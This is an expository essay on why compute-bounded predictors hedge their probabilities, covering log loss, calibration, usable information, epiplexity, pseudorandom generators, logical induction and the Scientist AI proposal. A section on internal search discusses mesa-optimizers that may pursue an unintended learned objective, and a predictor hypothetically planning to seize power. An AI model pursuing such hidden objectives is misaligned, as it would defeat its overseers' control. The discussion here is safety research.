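# Hedged probabilities as an alternative to deeper computation in bounded predictors

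## What does it mean to give a probability for something that could be computed?

In machine learning, a predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. A bounded predictor can use only a fixed amount of computation on each question, and some questions with definite answers need more. A hedge is the probability that such a predictor spreads over several answers when it cannot compute the right one. Work on hedges comes from mathematical logic, complexity theory and the study of trained neural networks. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, where some researchers hope to build powerful systems that only predict.

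The definition of pi determines the digit in decimal place 10²⁰, and a program that fits on a page would eventually find it. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), a single server ran for nearly 110 days to reach 314 trillion digits, a record at the time. Place 10²⁰ is more than 300,000 times as far out. Someone with a minute to judge whether the digit there is a 7 will probably give a probability of 10 per cent.

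Ten per cent is a sensible probability that the digit at place 10²⁰ is seven, although it's slightly odd to give one when the digit is already fixed. With enough computation the probability would go to 0 or 1, without any new fact about the world. The 10 per cent comes from a crude generalisation. Each of the ten values turns up about equally often in the digits computed so far, though nobody has proved that this continues for ever, and no one knows a shortcut that distinguishes place 10²⁰ from its neighbours. The probability therefore describes a large class of questions that look alike to anyone who cannot do the computation.

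Two more familiar kinds of uncertainty have different sources. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, whether a radioactive atom decays within its half-life is a matter of chance, and the probability stays at 50 per cent however much anyone knows or computes beforehand. A coin that has already landed under a cup also gets 50 per cent, but only because evidence is missing, and lifting the cup supplies it. For the digit of pi, all the evidence is available and only the computation is missing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this third kind "computational uncertainty" and keep the older term "epistemic uncertainty" for a shortage of data.

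Many real questions are more like the digit than the coin toss, because their answers follow from known facts but are hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fill about one page of code, but perfect play is computationally infeasible. A player who asks which side wins from a given position therefore has all the evidence needed and lacks only the computation. The equations of quantum physics are also short, but nobody can solve them exactly for large molecules, so chemists use their own approximate theories.

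Textbook probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If one statement logically implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem, including the one that gives the digit in place 10²⁰. An answer of 10 per cent breaks that rule. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved them, is the best-known attempt to say which such violations are reasonable.

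### Scoring a probability

A hedge can be compared with a definite answer by scoring both with log loss. This penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true outcome, measured in bits when the base is 2. A predictor that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, whichever digit is correct. The loss falls to zero if the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of 100 per cent, and is infinite if it gives that digit a probability of zero.

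The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, is its average log loss when outcomes follow it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely digits have 3.32 bits. A single digit of pi is a constant, so its entropy is 0 bits. The 3.32 bits are the entropy of the predictor's distribution over that digit. Unlimited computation would reduce the loss to zero, so all of the loss comes from not computing the digit.

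Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the extra loss from using the wrong distribution. If outcomes follow P and the predictor gives Q, it equals Σ P log₂ (P/Q). Suppose a predictor gives 7 a probability of 90 per cent on every distant digit and splits the rest evenly among the other nine values. If each value comes up a tenth of the time, the expected loss is 5.86 bits per digit, of which 3.32 bits are entropy and 2.54 bits are KL divergence.

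Claims given probability p are calibrated if a fraction p of them are true. If a predictor gives a 10 per cent probability of being a 7 to each of a thousand distant digits, and about a hundred of them are sevens, those claims are calibrated. Calibration is a property of a set of many claims, so a single claim about the digit at place 10²⁰ cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated on its own.

Sharpness is how far a predictor's probabilities lie from the base rate, towards 0 or 1. If a second predictor computes half of the thousand digits and assigns 10 per cent to each possible value of the others, it is just as well calibrated as the first, which computed none. A good calibration record therefore doesn't show how much a predictor has computed. But the second predictor is sharper, because its probabilities for "it is a 7" lie 0.09 from the base rate on average, compared with 0 for the first.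 Its mean log loss on the digits is also lower, at 1.66 bits compared with 3.32.

### Why predictors run out of computation

Computational limits affect reasoning from evidence as well as questions like the digit of pi. In Bayesian inference, the standard theory of such reasoning, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The rescaled numbers are the posterior probabilities. The multiplication is usually easy, and most of the computation goes into the rescaling.

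Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained is easy. Estimating how likely it is to have rained, given wet grass, requires adding up the probability of every way the grass could have become wet, including snow, sleet, the neighbour's sprinkler and all their combinations. Thirty unstated yes-or-no conditions make about a billion combinations, and a hundred make about 10³⁰. Sometimes the structure of a problem lets one skip most of the sum, but in general it does not. A reasoner who is also unsure which theory of the world is right has to average over the theories too.

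There are two broad ways around this. The first is to run a new approximate calculation for each question, for instance with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly among the possible explanations and reaches the likely ones more often. It can be slow, and it can get stuck near one group of explanations and miss others. The second is amortised inference, which uses a lot of computation to train a neural network once, so that the network can then answer many inference questions quickly, though still approximately.

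Amortised inference works to the extent that questions have something in common that a network can store. Training on ten thousand examples of wet lawns probably helps with the next lawn. The digits of pi are a hard case because, as far as anyone knows, one distant digit gives no usable information about another, so a network trained on a billion digits can do no better than the base rate when it predicts the next.

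The architecture also limits how much computation a model can do before it gives a probability. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic for an input of a given length. A network with 80 layers does 80 successive rounds of computation before it outputs a probability, whether the question is about the digit in place 12 or the digit in place 10²⁰. A longer question gets more arithmetic, because the network processes every word of it, but a harder question of the same length gets no more. Bengio and colleagues liken the output of a single pass through the network to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thought.

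Networks can get past the limit of a single pass by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back in, as language models do when they produce a chain of thought. The amount of computation can then vary, but it is still limited, and place 10²⁰ is about as far out of reach as before.

### Internal search

One way to use limited computation well is to search. A network asked who will win a game of Go could in principle try out some moves internally, look at the replies, and base its estimate on the best line it found. This is an example of internal search, in which a trained network generates candidate answers or plans and selects among them.

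*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for worrying about it. The paper uses a somewhat narrower notion, in which a system is an "optimizer" if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it works inside, so its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because the human who designed it did the searching. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

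Why would training produce such a thing, if nobody asked for it? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Say that a network must cope with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still open. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of its own search on the spot costs f(x) of them, and training has to spread what remains over all N situations. Each situation then gets

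(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. To put illustrative numbers on it, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of search cost 10 bits of training. With 5 situations, a network with no search at all gets 200 bits for each, and any search would lower the figure. With 100 situations, no search gives 10 bits each, and 50 bits of search give 55.

Their second argument is that a short program that solves any maze takes less space to write down than the list of turns through one long maze. A training process that favours simple networks might therefore arrive at the maze-solver even if it only ever saw one maze.

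Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that both arguments are speculative. They say that the toy model rests on many questionable simplifications and that they deliberately gave theoretical considerations instead of experiments. They also note that x has an upper limit, because a learned algorithm has limited computation when it runs. That limit could be rather low for a network of fixed depth that answers in a single pass.

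They see the danger in the mesa-objective. Training picks a network for its results on the training data, and several different objectives can give the same results there. In their example, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to find doors or to find red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a maze with a blue door and some other red object. If it learned to find red things, it will pursue them with the skill it acquired in training.

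Applying this to a pure predictor takes some work, because a pure predictor only outputs probabilities and most of the 2019 paper concerns reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act for reward. The paper's most relevant passage is about modelling people. Humans plan, so a network that predicts human behaviour well may need machinery that reproduces planning, and it might come to use the same machinery for itself. A predictor's answers also have effects, because people act on them. Bengio and colleagues describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which several different predictions would each come true if the system made them, so something has to determine which one it makes. A search that ranked candidate answers by their effects would be a serious problem in that case.

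Looking ahead in Go to estimate the winner and trying out factors of a large number are both internal searches. Such searches are much less alarming when they rank candidates by whether they are correct. But the training loss doesn't guarantee which criterion a learned search uses away from the training data. This concern doesn't apply to a predictor that never learned to search.

### Scientist AI

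Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a powerful system that only predicts. It is the subject of the 2025 paper and the research programme of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montréal. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany.

The design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data and weights them by their posterior probability. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories. This machine is a neural network that does amortised inference. It can train on synthetic examples from the world model, so computation limits its accuracy more than data does. It has no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, means of acting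 and goals together. The design keeps the intelligence, restricts the means of acting and tries to leave out the goals.

They coined "computational uncertainty" in this setting. They had in mind a network whose training stopped too early, so that it missed a likely theory or got the details of one slightly wrong. They observed that further training on synthetic examples would shrink the error without any new data. A few paragraphs later, they also apply the term to deliberation at the time of the question. Training and deliberation have separate compute budgets, and it matters which one is short. More training may well improve a forecast about molecules, but only computation at the time of the question helps with the digit in place 10²⁰.

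Hedging is more central than it first appears in the newer version of the design, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The network, now called the Predictor, is meant to output the Bayesian posterior, which is a fixed number once the data and the prior are given. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an earlier talk by Bengio (2025), showed how to use this. "Something harmful will happen" is uncertain, but "the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, and enough computation would settle it. Any question about the future therefore has a companion question about its posterior probability, whose answer could be computed, like a digit of pi. When the Predictor cannot settle the companion question, it has to hedge, and the 2026 paper treats the entropy of its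 answer as a measure of the computation it lacked.

It is less clear how internal search fits into this picture. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that a network short of computation is under constant pressure to use it efficiently, so any extra task, such as planning to seize power, would reduce its accuracy elsewhere. That is a reason to expect little search that doesn't improve predictions, but it doesn't apply to search that does, such as looking ahead in a game of Go. The 2026 paper directly addresses the possibility of an inner optimizer, replying that serious harm would need a coordinated pattern of errors over many safety questions, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss, whatever produces them. This reply doesn't rule out search, and Bengio and colleagues leave corrections for finite computation outside the scope of their accuracy claims.

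A bounded predictor trained with log loss may repeatedly meet questions that it could answer only by searching. It can hedge by spreading probability over the possible answers, losing a few bits each time. Does that option remove the pressure to develop internal search, or does training still reward any step towards search because the loss continues? If training does settle on hedging, how much does that harm people who needed the answer?

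## Why does log loss reward a hedge when the answer is out of reach?

Whether White can force a win from a given chess position always has a definite answer. In this example, the answer is yes for half of a large collection of positions. Counting the pieces on each side takes little computation and gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, while a deep computation that follows the possible lines of play gives it 99 per cent of the time. These figures are made up, and to keep the arithmetic simple, each method is as likely to err on positions White can win as on the others.

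A predictor with time only for the quick rule still has to choose how much probability to put on the rule's answer. If it puts 99 per cent there, it loses almost nothing when the rule is right but 6.64 bits when the rule is wrong, for an average loss of 2.00 bits. Putting 70 per cent there, which matches how often the rule is right, lowers the average loss to 0.88 bits.

| Method | Probability on its answer | Loss when right (bits) | Loss when wrong (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
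|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap rule, bluffing | 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.00 |
| No rule at all | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cheap rule, hedging | 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| Deep computation | 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Under log loss, deep computation scores best, followed by hedging and then bluffing. Bluffing, like any claim above about 86 per cent, scores worse than ignoring the position and answering 50 per cent every time. Hedging improves on that constant answer by only 0.12 bits, while deep computation gains another 0.80 bits.

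### Why the honest probability is best

Suppose a rule is right a fraction p of the time and the predictor puts probability q on its answers. The expected loss is

L(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q).

Up to a constant factor, the slope of this function is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q < p and positive when q > p, so the loss has a single minimum, at q = p. Any other q adds exactly the KL divergence between the rule's real accuracy p and the claimed accuracy q, which is 1.12 bits for the 99 per cent claim.

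Other scores can give different incentives. If a test only counts right answers, the simple rule scores 70 per cent whatever probability goes with it. If the penalty is 1 minus the probability on the true answer, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when q is 1, so the best policy is to report certainty. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, favours the hedge as log loss does, with an expected penalty of 0.21 for the honest 70 per cent and 0.29 for the bluff. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes both log loss and the Brier score as "strictly proper", which means that only the true probabilities minimise the expected score.

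### Where the lost bits go

A poor score can have several causes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 might come from perfect probabilities on a noisy problem or from bad probabilities on a predictable one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an exact split for log loss:

E[−log S_Y] = E[KL(C‖S)] + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X).

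Here X is the question, Y the true answer and S the distribution that the predictor gives. C is the distribution that the answers actually follow among all the questions that receive S. The left-hand side is the expected loss, and the terms on the right measure, in order:

- miscalibration, the cost of giving S when the true frequencies are C;
- unused information, meaning whatever the question reveals about the answer that is missing from S;
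- irreducible entropy, the uncertainty that remains for someone who has extracted everything from the question.

In the chess example, the position determines whether White can force a win, so the irreducible entropy is zero. The bluffing predictor's loss of 2.00 bits consists of 1.12 bits from miscalibration and 0.88 bits from unused information. The hedging predictor loses only the 0.88 bits from unused information.

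Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also prove a chain rule that divides unused information into stages. If the piece count adds nothing once the deep computation's answer is known, the deep computation would recover 0.80 of the 0.88 bits, and recovering the last 0.08 would take an even deeper computation. Suppose instead that the deep computation were perfect but 1 per cent of the answers had been recorded wrongly. The predictor would lose the same 0.08 bits, but this loss would be irreducible entropy, which no further computation could remove.

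In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues treat the entropy of the Predictor's answer as a measure of the computation it lacked. This is right on average if the predictor is calibrated and the questions have definite answers. When the predictor hedges at 70 per cent, the entropy is 0.88 bits, which is exactly the information it left unused. The measure fails when the predictor bluffs, because an answer of 99 per cent has an entropy of only 0.08 bits while the predictor loses 2.00 bits.

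Miscalibration can be corrected without analysing the chess positions any further. If the predictor's 99 per cent claims come true only 70 per cent of the time, replacing 99 with 70 wherever it appears lowers the loss on those claims from 2.00 bits to 0.88. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that no relabelling of the predictor's outputs can do better. To get below 0.88, the predictor has to distinguish positions that it currently treats alike.

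Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a group of patients to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a 60 per cent risk of cancer. The group might consist of two equal subgroups, one in which every patient has cancer and one in which only 20 per cent do. The classifier's log loss would then be 0.61 bits per patient higher than if it gave each subgroup its own rate, and no check of its calibration would detect this.

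Measuring the waste directly would require the true probabilities, which are usually unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound. They take the inputs to which a classifier gave roughly the same score, say 0.7, divide them into regions by their features, and compare the outcomes. If the rate of positive outcomes is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, the classifier has missed at least that difference. They found such losses in pretrained vision and language networks, notably where the test data differed from the training data. The method detects only differences between the chosen regions, so it could easily miss information that takes a long computation to extract.

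*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scores in general split into a calibration part and a part for everything else.

### Information that a bounded predictor can use

Unused information includes everything in the question that the predictor failed to use, even if it could not have used it. A loss of 0.88 bits is wasteful if the predictor had time for the deep computation, but it may be the best possible result if the predictor did not.

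Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the definition. They start with a predictive family V, the set of models that the predictor may use. The V-entropy of the answer given the question is the lowest expected log loss that models in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

where f[x](y) is the probability that model f gives to answer y on seeing question x. The usable information is the improvement over the best that the family can do without seeing the question:

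I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

They also require that a model can always ignore its input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative.

If the quick rule is the best the family can do with a chess position, the position contains 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits of usable information about the answer. Adding the deep computation to the family raises this to 0.92 bits. If the family includes every possible function, the usable information is 1 bit, and the definition becomes Shannon's mutual information. Enlarging the family never increases the V-entropy.

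*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version of the same quantity for a single question, which can be negative. Compared with answering 50 per cent, looking at the position improves the hedging predictor's score by 0.49 bits when the piece count points to the right answer and lowers it by 0.74 bits when it points to the wrong one. The piece count is right seven times in ten, so the average gain is the 0.12 bits above.

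The biggest difference between usable information and Shannon information is that computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone can recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so in Shannon's theory both contain the same information about the message's topic. For a language-processing model, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information about the topic and the plain text contains plenty, so decryption creates usable information. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, processing can't increase the information one variable contains about another. The deep chess computation is much like decryption, because it turns a position into the words "White wins", from which even a trivial model can predict the answer.

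### Counting the length of the program

A limit on speed alone is not enough, because someone could write the answers to all the chess positions into a table for the model to look up. The model would then be very fast and incur no loss, but it would be absurd to conclude that the questions were easy for it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, close the loophole by charging for the length of the program as well as for its errors. They consider every program P that can both compute the probability of any given outcome and draw random samples within a time limit T. Among these, P* is the one that minimises

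|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where X now stands for the whole dataset and |P| is the length of the program in bits. The expected log loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), a contraction of "epistemic complexity", and it measures how much structure the best program contains. A conditional version covers questions and answers. The program reads the questions without having to predict them, and its loss counts only the answers.

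To see the effect of the length term, suppose that the piece-counting rule takes 100 bits to write down and the deep computation 5,000. A program that always answers 50 per cent is so short that its length hardly matters. The total cost then depends on the number of positions:

| Positions | Always 50% (bits) | Cheap rule, hedging (bits) | Deep computation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 541 | 5,040 |
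| 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,744 | 5,242 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,913 | 5,808 |

With 500 positions, describing any rule takes more bits than it saves. With 3,000, the quick rule is the best program. With 10,000, the deep computation saves enough bits to justify its length if it fits within the time limit, and the time-bounded entropy is then 808 bits. Under a stricter limit, the quick rule remains the best program, and the time-bounded entropy of the same 10,000 answers is 8,813 bits. A table of answers never helps, because storing each yes or no takes one bit, as much as guessing it.

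Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks to estimate both quantities. They describe a network by encoding the training run that produced it, which usually takes far fewer bits than listing its weights. Their time limit therefore has to cover training as well as prediction. They regard this as an advantage over V-entropy, which limits only prediction time and so may refer to a model that would take too much computation to find. The estimates still take a lot of computation, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that they don't provide an easily computed signal that a network could train on directly.

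Finzi and colleagues estimated the split for web text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total in each case, and more than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable to the networks. The method doesn't separate genuine randomness from computational uncertainty, so the figures include both.

### When a near-uniform hedge is the best possible

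For some questions, one can prove, given a standard assumption, that no fast predictor does noticeably better than a uniform guess. The usual example is a pseudorandom generator, a fast deterministic program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The generator is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its output from n truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage, ε(k). Polynomial time means running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k.

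The only randomness in the output is the choice of seed, so its Shannon entropy is k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 9, that its time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers satisfies

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c,

where U_k is a uniformly random seed and c is a small constant. For a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, an observer with unlimited time faces 256 bits of uncertainty and a polynomial-time observer faces almost a million. (Strictly, the theorem is about what happens as k grows, so the figures are only an illustration.) Giving each output bit a probability of 50 per cent costs exactly n bits. No fast program of reasonable length can expect to save more than about two bits on that, over the whole string.

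The proof turns any successful predictor into a test for randomness. If a fast model saves at least t bits on a string compared with uniform guessing, it must have given that string at least 2^t times the uniform probability. Since probabilities sum to 1, a truly random n-bit string has at most a 2^−t chance of producing such a saving. Checking for the saving is fast because it only requires running the model. The generator's output can therefore produce it with probability at most 2^−t + ε(k), or else the check would distinguish the output from random bits. Adding up these probabilities for t from 1 to n limits the expected saving, rounded down to whole bits, to 1 + nε(k) bits, and the rounding adds at most one more bit to the bound.

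The theorem also bounds the epiplexity by c + nε(k), which is close to constant. The best fast program contains almost no structure, so training can reward only the uniform hedge.

All this assumes that secure generators exist, which is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Finzi and colleagues need a version that holds even against algorithms that receive extra advice for each input length. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but modern cryptography depends on them. The assumption also implies that a fast model that predicts such a function well in the easy direction must violate Bayes' rule.

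Theorem 9 also depends on the random seed being hidden, because someone who knew the seed could write it into a short program that reproduced the whole output quickly. The digits of pi have no hidden seed, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the 10 per cent hedge on a distant digit is still justified only by the lack of a known shortcut.

Cryptographers had similar measures long before this. In *Computational relative entropy*, Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2026) trace them to Andrew Yao, who asked how far one can compress a message when both compression and recovery have to be efficient. Håstad and colleagues later said that a source has pseudoentropy of at least k bits if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source with k bits of real entropy. Meyer and colleagues note that bounded observers can be fooled into thinking distributions are more random than they are. Under log loss,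 these observers should still predict as if the randomness were real.

### How the hedge changes with the time allowed

An observer with enough time to try every k-bit seed can list all the possible outputs and give each a probability of 2^−k, for a loss of k bits. This takes about 1.1 trillion trials for a 40-bit seed, which is feasible, but it is infeasible for a 256-bit seed. An observer with less time can still reduce its loss. If it can try half of the 40-bit seeds, it can spread half its probability evenly over their outputs and the other half evenly over all strings. On a million bits of output, it then loses 40 bits half of the time and 1,000,001 bits the rest, or about 500,000 on average. The best hedge therefore depends on the time limit as well as the question.

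A longer time limit never increases the minimum total of program length and loss, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But the loss alone can rise. Suppose the best program under a tight limit is 2,000 bits long and has a loss of 1,000 bits. A looser limit might allow a slower program that is 500 bits long and has a loss of 1,200 bits. Its total is 1,700 bits instead of 3,000, so it becomes the new P*, and the time-bounded entropy rises by 200 bits. V-entropy can't rise this way because it has no length term.

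Finzi and colleagues argue that the loss usually falls with more compute, assuming that larger networks learn more from each example and that returns to size and data diminish smoothly. They acknowledge exceptions, including a cellular-automaton experiment in which the epiplexity suddenly dropped once a network had enough compute to simulate the system step by step. Using typical exponents from measured scaling laws, they calculate that while compute is scarce, the part of the loss above its floor falls as compute to the power −0.07, so doubling the compute removes about 5 per cent of it.

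The loss on a single family of questions need not follow such a smooth curve. In the chess example, it would stay at 0.88 bits until the time limit was long enough for the deep computation, then drop straight to 0.08. If intermediate methods were available, such as looking only a few moves ahead, the loss would fall in several smaller steps. The smooth curves for language models are probably averages over many kinds of question, each with its own threshold.

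## Can probabilities for undecided mathematical statements be principled?

The case for hedging under log loss starts from a known frequency. If a quick rule gives the right answer for 70 per cent of the chess positions in a collection, 70 per cent is the best probability to assign to its answers. A single mathematical statement has no given collection to supply a frequency. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, could be grouped with famous open problems, claims that have survived billions of checks, or claims about primes, and these groups probably contain different proportions of true statements. A principled method would have to choose among such frequencies with limited computation, before anyone knows whether the statement is true.

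### Logical omniscience

The standard rules of probability require a reasoner to give every theorem a probability of 1, even theorems it hasn't proved yet. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience.

The usual defence of those rules is that someone whose probabilities break them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Avoiding every such loss is too strict a standard for mathematical statements. Suppose a reasoner offers bets on the value of a distant digit, charging 10 cents for each possible value and paying $1 if it is correct. Anyone who has computed the digit can buy the right bet and gain 90 cents for certain. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookie can exploit a reasoner this way by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

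The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), Good later distinguished perfect or "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which also covers decisions about how to reason. In 1977 he called estimates made in limited time "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that such estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

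In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that a reasoner's probabilities should respect an implication only once the reasoner has proved it. That removes the contradiction but puts almost no constraint on the probabilities before the proof. A reasoner could give a 99 per cent probability that an uncomputed digit of pi is 7, and this would be as acceptable as 10 per cent. Leonard Savage discussed remote digits of pi in the same year, and the demand that unknown digits get probabilities equal to their long-run frequencies goes back at least to him. Haim Gaifman defined coherent probabilities for logical sentences in 1964, and in 2004 he addressed reasoning with limited resources and probabilities for arithmetical statements.

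Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that probabilities a computer can approximate cannot meet three reasonable demands at once: a weak form of coherence, no extreme probabilities without proof, and growing certainty in a general law as all its instances are confirmed. Logical induction gives up the third demand.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, started from a test case instead of a list of axioms. The test case uses sentences of the form "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows. One arrow means exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the previous operation. For n = 1 the number is 27, and for n = 2 it is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. For n = 3 it is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. They think we will probably never know the first digit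 of that third number.

The right quick answer is log₁₀ 2, about 0.301. Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and 3^m begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of m log₁₀ 3 is less than log₁₀ 2. Because log₁₀ 3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as m grows, so 30.1 per cent of all powers of 3 begin with a 1. This is a case of Benford's law, which gives the leading digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

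But the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are a very thin selection from the powers of 3, and it is only a conjecture that they follow the same law. Even the right overall frequency would not be enough. If some fast rule picked out values of n for which a leading 1 was more common, a good predictor would use the rule. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that no such rule exists, and they define the assumption precisely. Take a set S of sentences, each provable or disprovable, whose members a program can recognise within a time limit. S is an "irreducible pattern" with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every program W,

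|r − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

Here m is any integer of at least 3, r is the fraction of true sentences among the first m members of S that W picks out within the time limit, and k(W) is the length of W in bits. The right-hand side allows roughly the fluctuations that a real biased coin would show, and allows larger ones for longer programs. If coin tosses decided which sentences were true, S would meet the condition with probability 1.

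A program could pass the original test by printing 0.301 every time. The generalised test therefore requires one algorithm whose probabilities tend to p along every irreducible pattern, without being given the patterns in advance.

The 2015 algorithm does this by looking for a good reference class. For sentence number N it considers the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and all programs shorter than log N bits that accept N. For each pair of programs X and Y, it goes through the sentences up to N that both accept and runs a time-limited proof search on each. It stops at the first sentence that the search can't settle. If a share F of the Q settled sentences are true, the penalty for a candidate P is the larger of the length of X and

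|F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)),

where K(Y) is the length of Y. The algorithm finds the largest penalty that any Y can force when the best X answers it, and returns the P for which that penalty is smallest. One can think of X as a proposed reference class and Y as an objection, in the form of a special subset where the frequency might differ. A good P is one for which every objection has a short answer.

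Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p. The program that recognises the pattern then keeps the penalty for p bounded against every objection. The same program, used as an objection, rules out any candidate far from p, because combining it with any short X picks out sentences that are true at a rate near p, and the penalty for missing that rate grows with Q.

The algorithm's running time is at most proportional to T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N), where T(N) is the time limit for the programs it consults. For the thousandth sentence, N⁴ alone is a trillion. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether the algorithm's probabilities converge for sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved, and whether any algorithm could both pass the test and tend towards coherent probabilities.

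### Prices that no fast trader can beat

A year later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) combined coherence in the limit with the right hedges on unpredictable sequences, though it defined unpredictability somewhat differently. It derived both properties from a single condition on a market in mathematical sentences.

A deductive process supplies the proofs. By day n it has produced a finite set of sentences Dₙ, and it never removes a sentence. The standard example is the set of all theorems provable in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. On day n, the market gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.

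A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy sets how many shares of finitely many sentences to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three of its negation and one of Goldbach, spending a net $2.47. Once the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the trader is ahead by 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false. Before the proof, truth assignments that make 1 + 1 = 2 false also count, and on the worst of these the trader is down $6.47.

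Exploitation depends on what a trader's holdings would be worth on each day n under every assignment of true and false that respects the logical connectives and agrees with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor over the deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

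Suppose a market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who bought one share a day would risk a limited sum before the proof appeared and then gain 50 cents a day forever, so the market could not be a logical inductor. This ban on unlimited profit from limited risk also restricts the prices of sentences that nobody will ever settle. If arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither one alone, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

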